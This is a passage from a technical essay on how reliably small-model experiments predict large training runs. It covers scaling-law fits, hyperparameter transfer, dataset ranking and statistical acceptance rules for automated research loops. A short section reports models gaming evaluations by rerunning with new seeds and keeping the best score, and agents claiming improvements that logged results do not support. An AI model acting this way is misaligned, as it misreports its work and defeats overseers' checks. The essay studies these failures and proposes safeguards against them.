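In practice E is unknown, which makes the forecast much less certain. Compare these two curves, where C is compute in arbitrary units:

2.0 + 1.5·C^(−0.1) and 1.7 + 1.8·C^(−0.0798).

Between 1 and 100 units, the two curves never differ by more than 0.007 in loss, which is less than the noise floor that Kim and colleagues measured. At a million units, the first curve gives a loss of 2.38 and the second gives 2.30. The second curve reaches 2.38 at about 210,000 units.

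Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same problem in four published ladders. For each, they looked for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one, and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Their predicted losses differed much less, because loss curves are nearly flat at that distance.

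Part of the disagreement came from a poor search for the best fit. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a search method with a proven bound on how far its answer is from the best one, but a better search doesn't remove the ambiguity. In an artificial dataset, two fits with errors within 1 per cent of the minimum gave compute predictions that differed 75-fold.

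The Chinchilla formula is less precise than its developers reported. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted it to 240 data points and got significantly different values for E and β. The original work also reported an exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute, with a confidence interval about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the underlying data from a published graph and found that the interval should be about 0.045 wide. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, a difference of 0.045 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.36. The main finding, that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, still holds.

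### Carrying settings from one size to the next

A series of models of increasing size is useful only if the settings suit every model in it, and a full search for those settings at the target size takes too much compute. Maximal update parametrization scales a network's settings with its width, so that values tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one.

Ordinary settings don't transfer to wider models because the same learning rate can change a wider layer's output more. Each unit in a layer multiplies its d inputs by weights and adds up the results. An optimizer such as AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. Many of these changes push the sum in the same direction, so one step can change the unit's output by an amount proportional to ηd. With the same learning rate, the output changes about four times as much in a layer with 1,024 inputs as in one with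 256. Maximal update parametrization makes the learning rate of such layers inversely proportional to their width, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 1,024. It also rescales the initial weights and uses separate rules for the first and last layers.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) used this method to tune large networks through small ones. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate changed as the network got wider, and wide networks sometimes did worse than narrow ones. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) reports that the best learning rate, learning-rate schedule and variance of the initial weights stay the same as width increases under the new scaling. The developers of *YuLan-Mini* (2024), an open language model, adopted the new scaling after settings from a model with 50 million parameters had made training unstable at the target size.

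The original method covers only width, but a target run usually also has more layers and more training text. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes later extensions to depth and cites evidence that the benefit appears mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. When settings fail to transfer, a good idea may appear to stop working at scale.

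### How much tuning small models need

Many researchers believe that scaling laws fitted to very small models can't be trusted. According to Lourie and colleagues, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, found many published laws hard to reproduce and judged laws unreliable if they were fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. In the field's two most influential studies, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than text, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models, such as how to count parameters and how to tune.

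Lourie and colleagues argue that the laws exist even at 4 million parameters, but researchers miss them because they tune too little. They trained models on web text with randomly sampled values for seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted the law to the best losses. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to choose details of the method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test.

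To see how much the search mattered, they repeated the fit with fewer configurations per size:

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

No other factor mattered as much. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training greatly improved the forecast, but a rough law was visible even without it.

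Small models need this much search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73 per cent chance of at least one such result at 134 million parameters but only a 28 per cent chance at 4 million, where it takes 16 tries to reach 73 per cent. Even such a result is far from good enough, because 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 in loss per token, many times the gain from a typical improvement.

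The number of settings that matter also falls as models grow. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of settings, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably affects the loss. In their larger models, γ fell to 1. If seed noise is negligible, the gap between the best of M random configurations and the true optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−2/γ). A gap that takes 100 runs to reach when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3.

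This is a problem for a search loop that tests each idea once in a very small model with default settings. The idea's score depends heavily on whether those settings suit it, more than it would in a larger model.

The fitted law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, or roughly 0.014 in loss per token at four or five characters per token. This is a good forecast of the loss, but an error of that size could hide a difference of 0.005 between two methods, unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

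Lourie and colleagues' optimistic findings can be reconciled with the survey's pessimistic ones, which concern laws as researchers had actually fitted them, usually with far less tuning. The new result shows what is possible with hundreds of runs per model size, for one family of models on one dataset. The model in the final test was also only eight times larger than the largest one in the fit. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, that is 64 times the compute, and a company's target run may use many thousands of times more.

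### Where the normalization layers go

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to normalize the numbers in a Transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to its input. The original design normalized the sum (post-norm), which made training delicate. In 2018 other researchers moved the normalization ahead of the layer's own calculation (pre-norm). An influential comparison a year later gave mixed results, and only a theoretical analysis in 2020 settled the matter in favour of pre-norm.

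Lourie and colleagues used 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-norm, which was harder to tune, they used 511, 512 and 128 at those sizes. When training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole comparison used about as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters each.

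The researchers first checked whether the best losses followed the pattern their theory predicts near an optimum, and whether tuning got easier as model size increased. Pre-norm passed both checks easily, but post-norm passed only weakly, and many of its configurations still clustered around a poor loss at the larger sizes. Models with the same loss had similar benchmark scores in both designs, so the researchers could compare the designs by loss alone. Pre-norm had the better loss curve across the sizes they tested.

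Beyond those sizes, which design was predicted to win depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss, E. The curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own E, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Lourie and colleagues had already warned about this problem. When they fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of E. Far enough beyond the data, comparing two extrapolated laws amounts to comparing two unreliable estimates of E. They therefore advise against choosing the method with the lowest predicted final loss, and give more weight to the curves near the data and to how hard each method is to tune.

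They chose pre-norm for these reasons, which matches current practice. But they already knew the accepted answer, and one of their two extrapolations favored the alternative. A more convincing test would apply this approach to several open questions and record the predictions before anyone trained the large models.

### Ranking training datasets

Developers often train one small model for each option, without fitting a curve, and assume that the best option at that size will also be best at the target size. Testing this assumption requires training large models for the rejected options too, which *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did for training datasets.

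The researchers compared 25 datasets, some from different sources and others made by filtering the same text in different ways. For each dataset, they trained models at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. At every size except the largest, they stopped two of the three runs a quarter of the way through. They scored each model by its average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of datasets, they then checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models, whose scores they averaged over the three seeds.

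Scores from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would do better at the largest size in about 80 per cent of pairs, using roughly 2 per cent of the compute. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent. About 60 of the 300 predictions were therefore wrong. Some of those pairs may have been near ties that the small models could not have predicted, because scores at the largest size varied between seeds by up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets.

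Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none ranked the datasets better than a single size with the same compute. In principle a fitted curve should help, because it can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't. Errors in the fit probably outweighed the benefit of the information about trends. They also set the learning rate and batch size by a formula instead of searching at each size. If Lourie and colleagues are right about tuning, this could have weakened the laws at the smallest sizes.

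The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well small runs rank ordinary research ideas, because some of these datasets differ a great deal, while an automated search often compares two versions of a program that are almost equally good. Lourie and colleagues limit their claims to changes in the model with the data held fixed, so their results don't show that small runs can rank datasets.

### Why loss is easier to predict than task scores

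Across a series of small models of increasing size, loss can improve steadily while a benchmark score stays near zero. Suppose a question has a 20-token answer and the model must get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 80 per cent, it produces the whole answer 1.2 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Over the same range, the loss per token falls smoothly from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05.

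Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because the score doesn't change until the correct option becomes the most probable one. To forecast such scores, researchers usually predict the loss first and then convert it with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The conversion adds its own errors to those of the first step. Small models also tend to sit on the flat part of the curve, which makes the steep part hard to predict from their scores. Some scores get worse with scale before they improve. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably.

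Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing losses. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size or architecture differs. A method that reaches a given loss with less compute therefore reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. Comparing losses doesn't work for choosing between datasets, since different text can teach different abilities at the same loss. The case in which fine-tuning reversed the order of Muon and AdamW suggests that the finding may not always hold after fine-tuning.

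Researchers who do need task scores can choose benchmarks on which small models' scores are informative. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating benchmarks by their ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. This ratio explained 63 per cent of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models' scores led to the right choice of dataset. Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone, because the differences between models have to be large relative to the fluctuation in each model's score.

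Using checkpoints saves compute because they come from a run the researcher needs anyway. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, so they show which benchmarks are noisy without measuring the noise floor between runs.

The most effective change was replacing the usual score with bits per byte, here the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion.

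| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These gains come partly from predicting something easier. Heineman and colleagues rank the small and large models by the same measure, so the second column shows how well small models predict the large models' bits per byte, not how many problems the large models will solve. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and changed only the small models' measure, using the probability of the correct answer. Their predictions on two programming benchmarks then improved from little better than guessing to about 80 per cent correct. On the two mathematics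 benchmarks, predictions stayed near guessing unless they also changed the target.

Bits per byte is not always easier to forecast. Heineman and colleagues extrapolated from models of up to about 1 billion parameters to one with 13 billion. Using bits per byte reduced the forecast error on 73 per cent of benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent.

### The cost of checking a forecast

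Lourie and colleagues report that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model, rather than final training runs, though they give no percentage. Much of the compute for experiments goes into decisions that nobody can check directly. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a run at a tenth of the target size takes 1 per cent of the compute of a target run, and a run at a quarter of the size takes about 6 per cent. Comparing the old and new methods once at a quarter of the size takes about 12 per cent of the compute of a target run. Comparing them at full size with 16 runs per method, enough to reliably detect an effect equal to the noise floor, would take 32 target runs.

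Developers usually do the target run once, with the method they chose, so they learn whether its loss matched the forecast but not whether the rejected method would have done better. Magnusson and colleagues point out that earlier ways of choosing training data were supported only by this kind of evidence, such as one impressive large model or a small forecasting error. They needed about 820,000 hours on H100 processors to test the decisions themselves, although their largest models had only 1 billion parameters.

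One target run is also a weak test of a precise forecast. Heineman and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model's scores varied across its last 30 checkpoints, and that forecasts tended to be worse on benchmarks where the scores varied more. A forecast that misses by less than this variation may be accurate only by luck.

Testing a scaling law on an intermediate run is more practical than waiting for the target run, because developers can still change their plans before using the target run's compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding some runs out of the fit and checking both the size and the pattern of the prediction errors on them. For example, if the law predicts too low a loss at every larger size, the curve probably has the wrong shape. *(Mis)Fitting* lists several scaling-law papers whose authors did not validate the laws they fitted.

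## Rules for accepting a change in an automated research loop

The acceptance rule determines whether a candidate becomes the new champion. Each decision affects later ones, because the next change starts from the champion's program and has to beat its score. If the loop accepts a useless change because of a lucky score, later changes may have to beat a score that the champion would rarely match if rerun.

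### Beating the champion's recorded score

The simplest rule stores the champion's score and keeps any change that beats it. Suppose a loop tries 700 changes that have no effect, and that the scores vary independently from run to run. The first change is as likely as the baseline to have the better score, so the loop keeps it with probability 1/2. It keeps the second change only if that has the best of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and the k-th with probability 1/(k + 1). On average it keeps

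1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

changes. That is a low rate of false acceptance, but the stored score is now the best of 701. If the scores follow a bell curve, it overstates the champion's quality by about 3.1 noise floors, an example of the winner's curse. A new idea with a true gain of one noise floor would need a very lucky run to beat it.

| Useless changes tried | Useless changes kept | Overstatement of the champion's score, in noise floors | Chance of accepting a gain of one noise floor |
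|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2% |

After 700 useless changes, the loop has recorded 3.1 noise floors of false progress. It then accepts even a real gain of two noise floors only about one time in seven.

Large real gains make false acceptances more common. Suppose that after 350 useless changes the loop finds an improvement so large that it passes with any seed. The stored score then comes from a single ordinary run again, and useless changes can easily beat it. After another 350 useless changes, the loop has kept about 11 of the 700, instead of the 6 it would have kept without the large gain.

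### Rerunning the champion

The loop can avoid an inflated record by retraining the champion with a new seed alongside each candidate. The loop then accepts a gain of one noise floor 76 per cent of the time, however long the search has lasted. But each candidate takes two training runs, and the loop accepts half of all useless changes, or 350 of 700.

Slightly harmful changes pass almost as often. A change that makes the method worse by a tenth of a noise floor wins 47 per cent of these comparisons. If all 700 changes were like this and their effects added up, the loop would accept about 330 of them, and the champion would end up 33 noise floors worse. With a stored score, the loop would accept at most about six, and the champion would end up less than one noise floor worse. The inflated record therefore protects the champion from gradual decline, but it also blocks most real gains.

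A compromise that uses less compute is to rerun only the winning candidates and store their new scores instead of the winning ones. In the example with 700 useless changes, this rule still accepts about 110. Each new score is unbiased when the loop stores it, but champions with lucky new scores last longer, so the stored score is usually still too good.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy described a loop of this kind, called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and commits the edit if the validation loss improves. According to Garry's List, the loss is measured in bits per byte so that changes to the vocabulary don't distort the comparison. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, which together made training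 a larger model 11 per cent faster.

The larger model was part of nanochat, Karpathy's codebase for training language models. Contributors compete to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. The target is a score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports that the changes came from a search on a model with a depth setting of 12 and cut the record for a model of depth 24 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

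CORE is a noisy score. Karpathy trained the previous record program seven times with identical settings and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with an average of 0.2571. Three runs missed the target. He trained the new version five times, using 8 per cent less text per parameter, and it averaged 0.2690. The increase of 0.012 is almost four times its standard error if the new runs vary as much as the old ones did. The validation loss also fell slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808.

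These runs are good evidence that the bundle of changes works, because they were new runs of a larger model and the search had not been guided by CORE. But the repeated runs differed only because training is slightly non-deterministic, so they don't show how much the gain depends on the seed or the order of the data. Karpathy found that shuffling the data files alone could give slightly better results.

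The runs also provide little evidence about each change, because they tested all 20 at once. Although gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the improvements were additive, some of the changes may do nothing, or do a little harm that the others outweigh.

We can't use the calculation with 700 useless changes to work out how many of the 20 were lucky, because the real gains among them would have changed the odds. But noise can account for only a small part of the total progress on this kind of task. In a later test that *AutoScientists* describes, autoresearch lowered the validation loss from 0.998 to about 0.978 bits per byte in 65 experiments. The noise floor was about 0.0007, so the total gain was almost 30 times the noise floor, while luck alone would produce a gain of two or three times the noise floor.

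Better proposals make an accepted change more likely to be real, although the rule is still just as likely to accept a useless change. When some critics said autoresearch was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings, Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. He said on Hacker News that a second round cut the time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours after he told the agent to take ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun. Other people had already tested those ideas, so they were more likely to work than untested ones.

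A success is harder to judge when nobody reports the failures. METR notes that the number of failed attempts behind the speedrun's four AI-credited records is unknown, as is the compute the agents used. One of those agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that people had missed for months. Until the bug was fixed, any experiment that changed only this setting would have compared two identical programs, and any difference in score would have been due to chance.

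### False wins in agents' records

Autoresearch keeps or rejects a change by comparing two numbers. When agents judge their results more freely, they make more mistakes. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi and colleagues compared agents' verdicts with the logged results of 310 speedrun experiments and 150 experiments on Chip-Bench, where agents improve hardware designs. They counted an improvement as real if the logged result beat the best earlier result in that run.

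| Agent's verdict | Speedrun: real improvement | Speedrun: later experiment built on it | Chip-Bench: real improvement | Chip-Bench: later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

On the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were somewhat informative, because claimed improvements were real much more often than results the agents dismissed. But the agents built on nearly everything they called an improvement, so most of their follow-up experiments started from a change that had not actually helped. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the loss more than most configuration changes did. On Chip-Bench, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent had not judged.

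Software that enforced even the simplest rule would have rejected every false win, because by this definition none of them beat the best score so far. The definition relies on the logged score rather than on repeated runs, so some of the improvements it counts as real may be due to luck.

Reruns don't help if the agent can choose which ones to count. In the post-training tasks that Shi and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 seldom broke the rules, but in three of their four violations they reran the same recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. To prevent this, the loop's own software could choose the seeds and record every run.

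### Rerunning borderline gains

*AutoScientists* calls the damage from false acceptances "champion pollution", because every later comparison uses a corrupted baseline. Its agents follow a stricter rule. If σ is the noise floor and Δ is the candidate's measured gain over the champion, they

- accept the candidate if Δ is greater than 2σ,
- rerun it with a second seed if Δ is between 0 and 2σ, and accept it only if both runs beat the champion,
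- reject it if Δ is zero or less.

The system estimates σ from these reruns, so it needs no extra runs for calibration. If dᵢ is the difference between the two scores of the i-th rerun program, the estimate from n programs is

σ = √(Σ dᵢ² / 2n).

The 2 accounts for the difference between two runs having twice the variance of a single run. Until the system has rerun three programs, it uses a cautious default, and after five it fixes σ for the rest of the search. The 95% interval for an estimate from five pairs runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so the system may fix a threshold that is much too low or too high.

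The rule is also less strict than it looks, because the champion's score is noisy too. If that score comes from one ordinary run, a useless change beats it by more than 2σ about 8 per cent of the time. Counting the reruns, the rule accepts 34 per cent of useless changes and 65 per cent of gains of one noise floor, compared with 50 and 76 per cent for the simplest rule. If the champion's average were known exactly, the stricter rule would accept 26 and 73 per cent. A few extra runs of the champion would therefore lower both error rates, and the loop could reuse those runs in many comparisons.

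In the paper's main test of a long search, AutoScientists and autoresearch both started from a champion with a loss of 0.9777. AutoScientists accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, though one of the seven was a recalibration of the champion's score rather than a change to the method. Autoresearch accepted none in 100 experiments, and its best attempt scored 0.9783.

The total gain of 0.0047 is nearly seven times the noise floor, much more than luck would usually produce in 93 attempts. Autoresearch's failure to beat the champion with any of its 100 changes is harder to interpret. If all the changes had been as good as the champion, and the champion's 0.9777 had been an ordinary score, the chance that none would win would have been only 1 in 101. So either most of the changes were harmful or 0.9777 was a lucky score. The champion was the best of about 50 earlier experiments,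 so some luck is likely.

The comparison doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributed. AutoScientists also has teams of agents that criticise each other's proposals and share results. The paper's ablations remove several of these features but never the acceptance rule. Each system also ran this test only once.

A false rejection can last for the whole search. The agents record failed directions in a shared list, and an agent must explain what is different before trying one again. This saves compute when the idea is bad, but it also makes agents less likely to retry a good idea that had an unlucky seed. The system does record a candidate as a near miss if it fails its second run, so agents can return to it.

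### Tests that stay valid when checked repeatedly

A loop could save compute by adding runs until the result is clear, but with an ordinary significance test this produces more false positives. Suppose a researcher runs a 5 per cent test after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result. If the two methods are equally good, the researcher will still find a significant difference about 14 per cent of the time.

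ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that allows any number of checks. It compares the candidate and the champion on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The test treats each remaining question as a bet on the candidate. Its wealth E starts at 1, and after each question it changes to

E × (1 + λ) if the candidate was right, or E × (1 − λ) if the champion was right.

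With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5 per cent level, and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one early loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the champion, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth cannot exceed 1, no matter when the test stops. If more than one in twenty such candidates reached a wealth of 20, they alone would raise the average above 1. The false acceptance rate is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the loop checks.

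ZayxShawn tested this rule on agents that improve their own instructions. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed while another model proposed edits to their prompts. In the main experiments, the agents answered school mathematics questions. ZayxShawn used 40 questions to choose between prompts and a separate 120 to determine which accepted edits had really helped.

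In one experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. In the other, no large improvement was possible, and the agents' answers varied randomly. The table compares PACE with the rule of accepting any higher score.

| Experiment | Parameters | Edits accepted per run, simple rule | False acceptances, simple rule | Edits accepted per run, PACE | False acceptances, PACE |
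|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement available | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Real improvement available | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0% |

PACE's 33 per cent figures each come from a single accepted edit, since an average of 0.3 edits over three runs means one acceptance. The percentage is probably an average over runs. If so, PACE made one false acceptance at each of the two smaller sizes, while the simple rule made dozens. The smallest model's accuracy also fell by 4.9 points under the simple rule.

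An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE when the real improvement was large. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring strong evidence, and the betting rule mainly reduced the number of questions needed. In that experiment, PACE needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

PACE also misses some real gains. When the available gain was about 18 percentage points, PACE achieved 14 points on average and the simple rule achieved all 18, although 17 per cent of the edits the simple rule accepted were harmful. If each of the 40 questions counts once, a candidate must lead by at least eight questions, or 20 points, to pass. With λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63 per cent of the questions that count, so a candidate that wins 55 per cent may never pass, however many questions are used. A smaller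 λ would make such gains detectable but require more questions.

The 5 per cent limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate, not to the whole search, so 700 useless candidates could still produce up to 35 false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried a method that controls false discoveries across the search, but at its strictest setting the method missed the real improvement. The limit also isn't fully guaranteed for candidates that the model proposes after seeing earlier scores on the same questions.

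### The price in training runs and lost gains

PACE changes an agent's instructions, so each extra comparison takes only one answer from each version. Testing a change to a training recipe takes much more compute. To rule out a lucky seed, the loop would have to compare pairs of training runs instead of answers to questions, and even a candidate that won every comparison would need eight pairs.

The table compares the rules in two cases, a useless change and a change that improves the score by one noise floor. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that no two runs share a seed. The AutoScientists row also assumes that the champion's score comes from one ordinary run.

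| Rule | Training runs per change | Useless changes accepted | Gains of one noise floor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the stored score, at the start | 1 | 50% | 76% |
| Beat the stored score, after 700 useless changes | 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Beat a new run of the champion | 2 | 50% | 76% |
| AutoScientists | About 1.5 | 34% | 65% |
| PACE's test, with up to 16 pairs of runs | 28 to 32 | 2% | 49% |
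| Ordinary 5 per cent test, 16 runs per method | 32 | 2.5% | 81% |

PACE's test does worse than the ordinary one here because it uses only the winner of each pair and ignores the size of the difference. It also stops early only when it accepts a change, so testing a useless change takes almost the full budget.

A strict rule also reduces the number of ideas the loop can try. With 32 runs per change, 700 runs are enough for about 22 ideas, or 43 if the loop reuses the champion's runs. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that limiting repeated attempts at the same idea could free some compute. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36 per cent of the experiments but brought only 10 per cent of the real gain.

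The loop can do better by testing every idea once and repeating only the promising ones. Suppose one idea in ten improves the score by one noise floor, the others have no effect, and the loop already has 16 runs of the champion. It trains each candidate once and drops it unless it beats the champion's average by at least one noise floor. Each remaining candidate gets 16 new runs and has to pass the 5 per cent test, which excludes the candidate's first score.

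With 700 runs, the two-stage loop can try about 170 ideas, of which 17 are real gains. On average, it accepts about 7 of those gains and fewer than one useless idea. If every idea got all 16 runs, 700 runs would cover only 43 ideas and lead to accepting between three and four real gains and one useless idea. The two-stage loop wrongly drops half of the real gains after a single run, but it still finds about twice as many because it tries about four times as many ideas.

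### Progress signals and certification

In the two-stage loop, the system uses the single run to choose what to test next and the new runs to judge whether the idea works. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all automated research should separate these two jobs, as fuzzing does. Fuzzing finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Few inputs expose a bug, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches, called its coverage, and favours inputs that reach new parts. Coverage guides the search, but only a crash or a failed safety check counts as a bug.

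He and colleagues want a similar progress signal for research. It should be practical to compute for every experiment, predict real discoveries, and remain useful when an agent tries to maximise it. They suggest measuring whether an experiment rules out an explanation or sharpens a prediction, but don't claim to have found a measure that works in general. Even coverage is imperfect, since the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't always find the most bugs.

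The final decision should use evidence that was unavailable to the search, such as a hidden test or a replication. He et al. propose returning only the verdict to the search, never the score, so that the search cannot gradually adapt to the test. They predict that this will reduce false discoveries but have not yet tested this. As support, they cite the gap on MLE-bench between choosing by validation score and choosing by test score, but this evidence is weak because luck and unreliable scoring explain part of the gap.

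*AutoScientists* gives a good example of a final test. Its agents improved Kermut, a method that predicts how mutations affect proteins, using only one set of laboratory measurements. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.747 to 0.840. The researchers then froze the method and applied it to all 217 sets in the benchmark, where the average correlation also rose, from 0.657 to 0.700, but by less than half as much. They had chosen a set on which Kermut did poorly, so part of the difference may be that this set had more room for improvement. The average squared error, which the agents had not tried to reduce, got slightly worse.

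A final test of all the changes together takes little compute if the total gain is large. When the noise floor is known, two runs per method have a good chance of detecting a gain of three noise floors. Confirming each change separately takes far more compute. For the 20 changes that autoresearch found, a researcher could remove one change at a time and compare each reduced program with the full one. Detecting effects of one noise floor would take 16 runs of each of the 21 programs, or 336 runs. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would raise the total to about 630, nearly as many as the original search. Two changes that do the same job could also both look useless, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

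A final test can stop the system from reporting a false discovery, but it can't recover the compute used on false leads. If the system also trains a model on the outcomes of its experiments, errors in the progress signal can affect its later ideas. Rerunning the same code with new seeds can't separate the effect of an idea from the effect of its implementation, so certifying the idea would also require new implementations.

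Human maintainers can reject changes on grounds that a score doesn't measure. nanochat's maintainers require a change to work for models of different depths, and they weigh any gain against the complexity it adds to the code. An automated loop could similarly require a larger gain from changes that add more code. This would keep out some useless changes without extra training runs, but it would also reject small real gains that need complicated code.

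## Training models on experimental results as reward

In the loops described so far, the model that proposes ideas has fixed weights and can learn from earlier experiments only by reading about them in its prompt. Developers can also use the results to update the weights, so that the model proposes better ideas from the start.

The simpler method is to fine-tune the model only on accepted ideas. The system samples many ideas from the model, tests them, and trains the model to give the text of the accepted ones a higher probability. It can then repeat the cycle with the updated model.

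Reinforcement learning uses the rejected ideas too. In a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model gives a group of answers to one prompt and a verifier assigns each a reward. The training program then calculates the advantage of each answer,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The reward can be a pass/fail verdict or the score itself.

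### Learning from a proof checker

Both methods work best when the verifier makes few mistakes. AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learns from the results of Lean's proof checks. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, one language model translates mathematical problems into Lean and another tries to prove them. At each step, the prover receives the current goal and the facts already proved, and chooses a tactic. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

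According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's translator converted about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, and its prover's general training covered 80 million formal problems. For a hard new problem, AlphaProof generates variants and continues training on those alone. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

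The translator's mistakes do little harm to the training data. If Lean accepts a proof of a mistranslated statement, the proof is still valid for that statement, and the prover can learn from it.

False rejections do occur. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), another system that learns from Lean, treats a timeout as a failure, so a correct proof that takes too long to check gets no reward. The system loses a good example without learning from a bad one.

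### False acceptances in the training data

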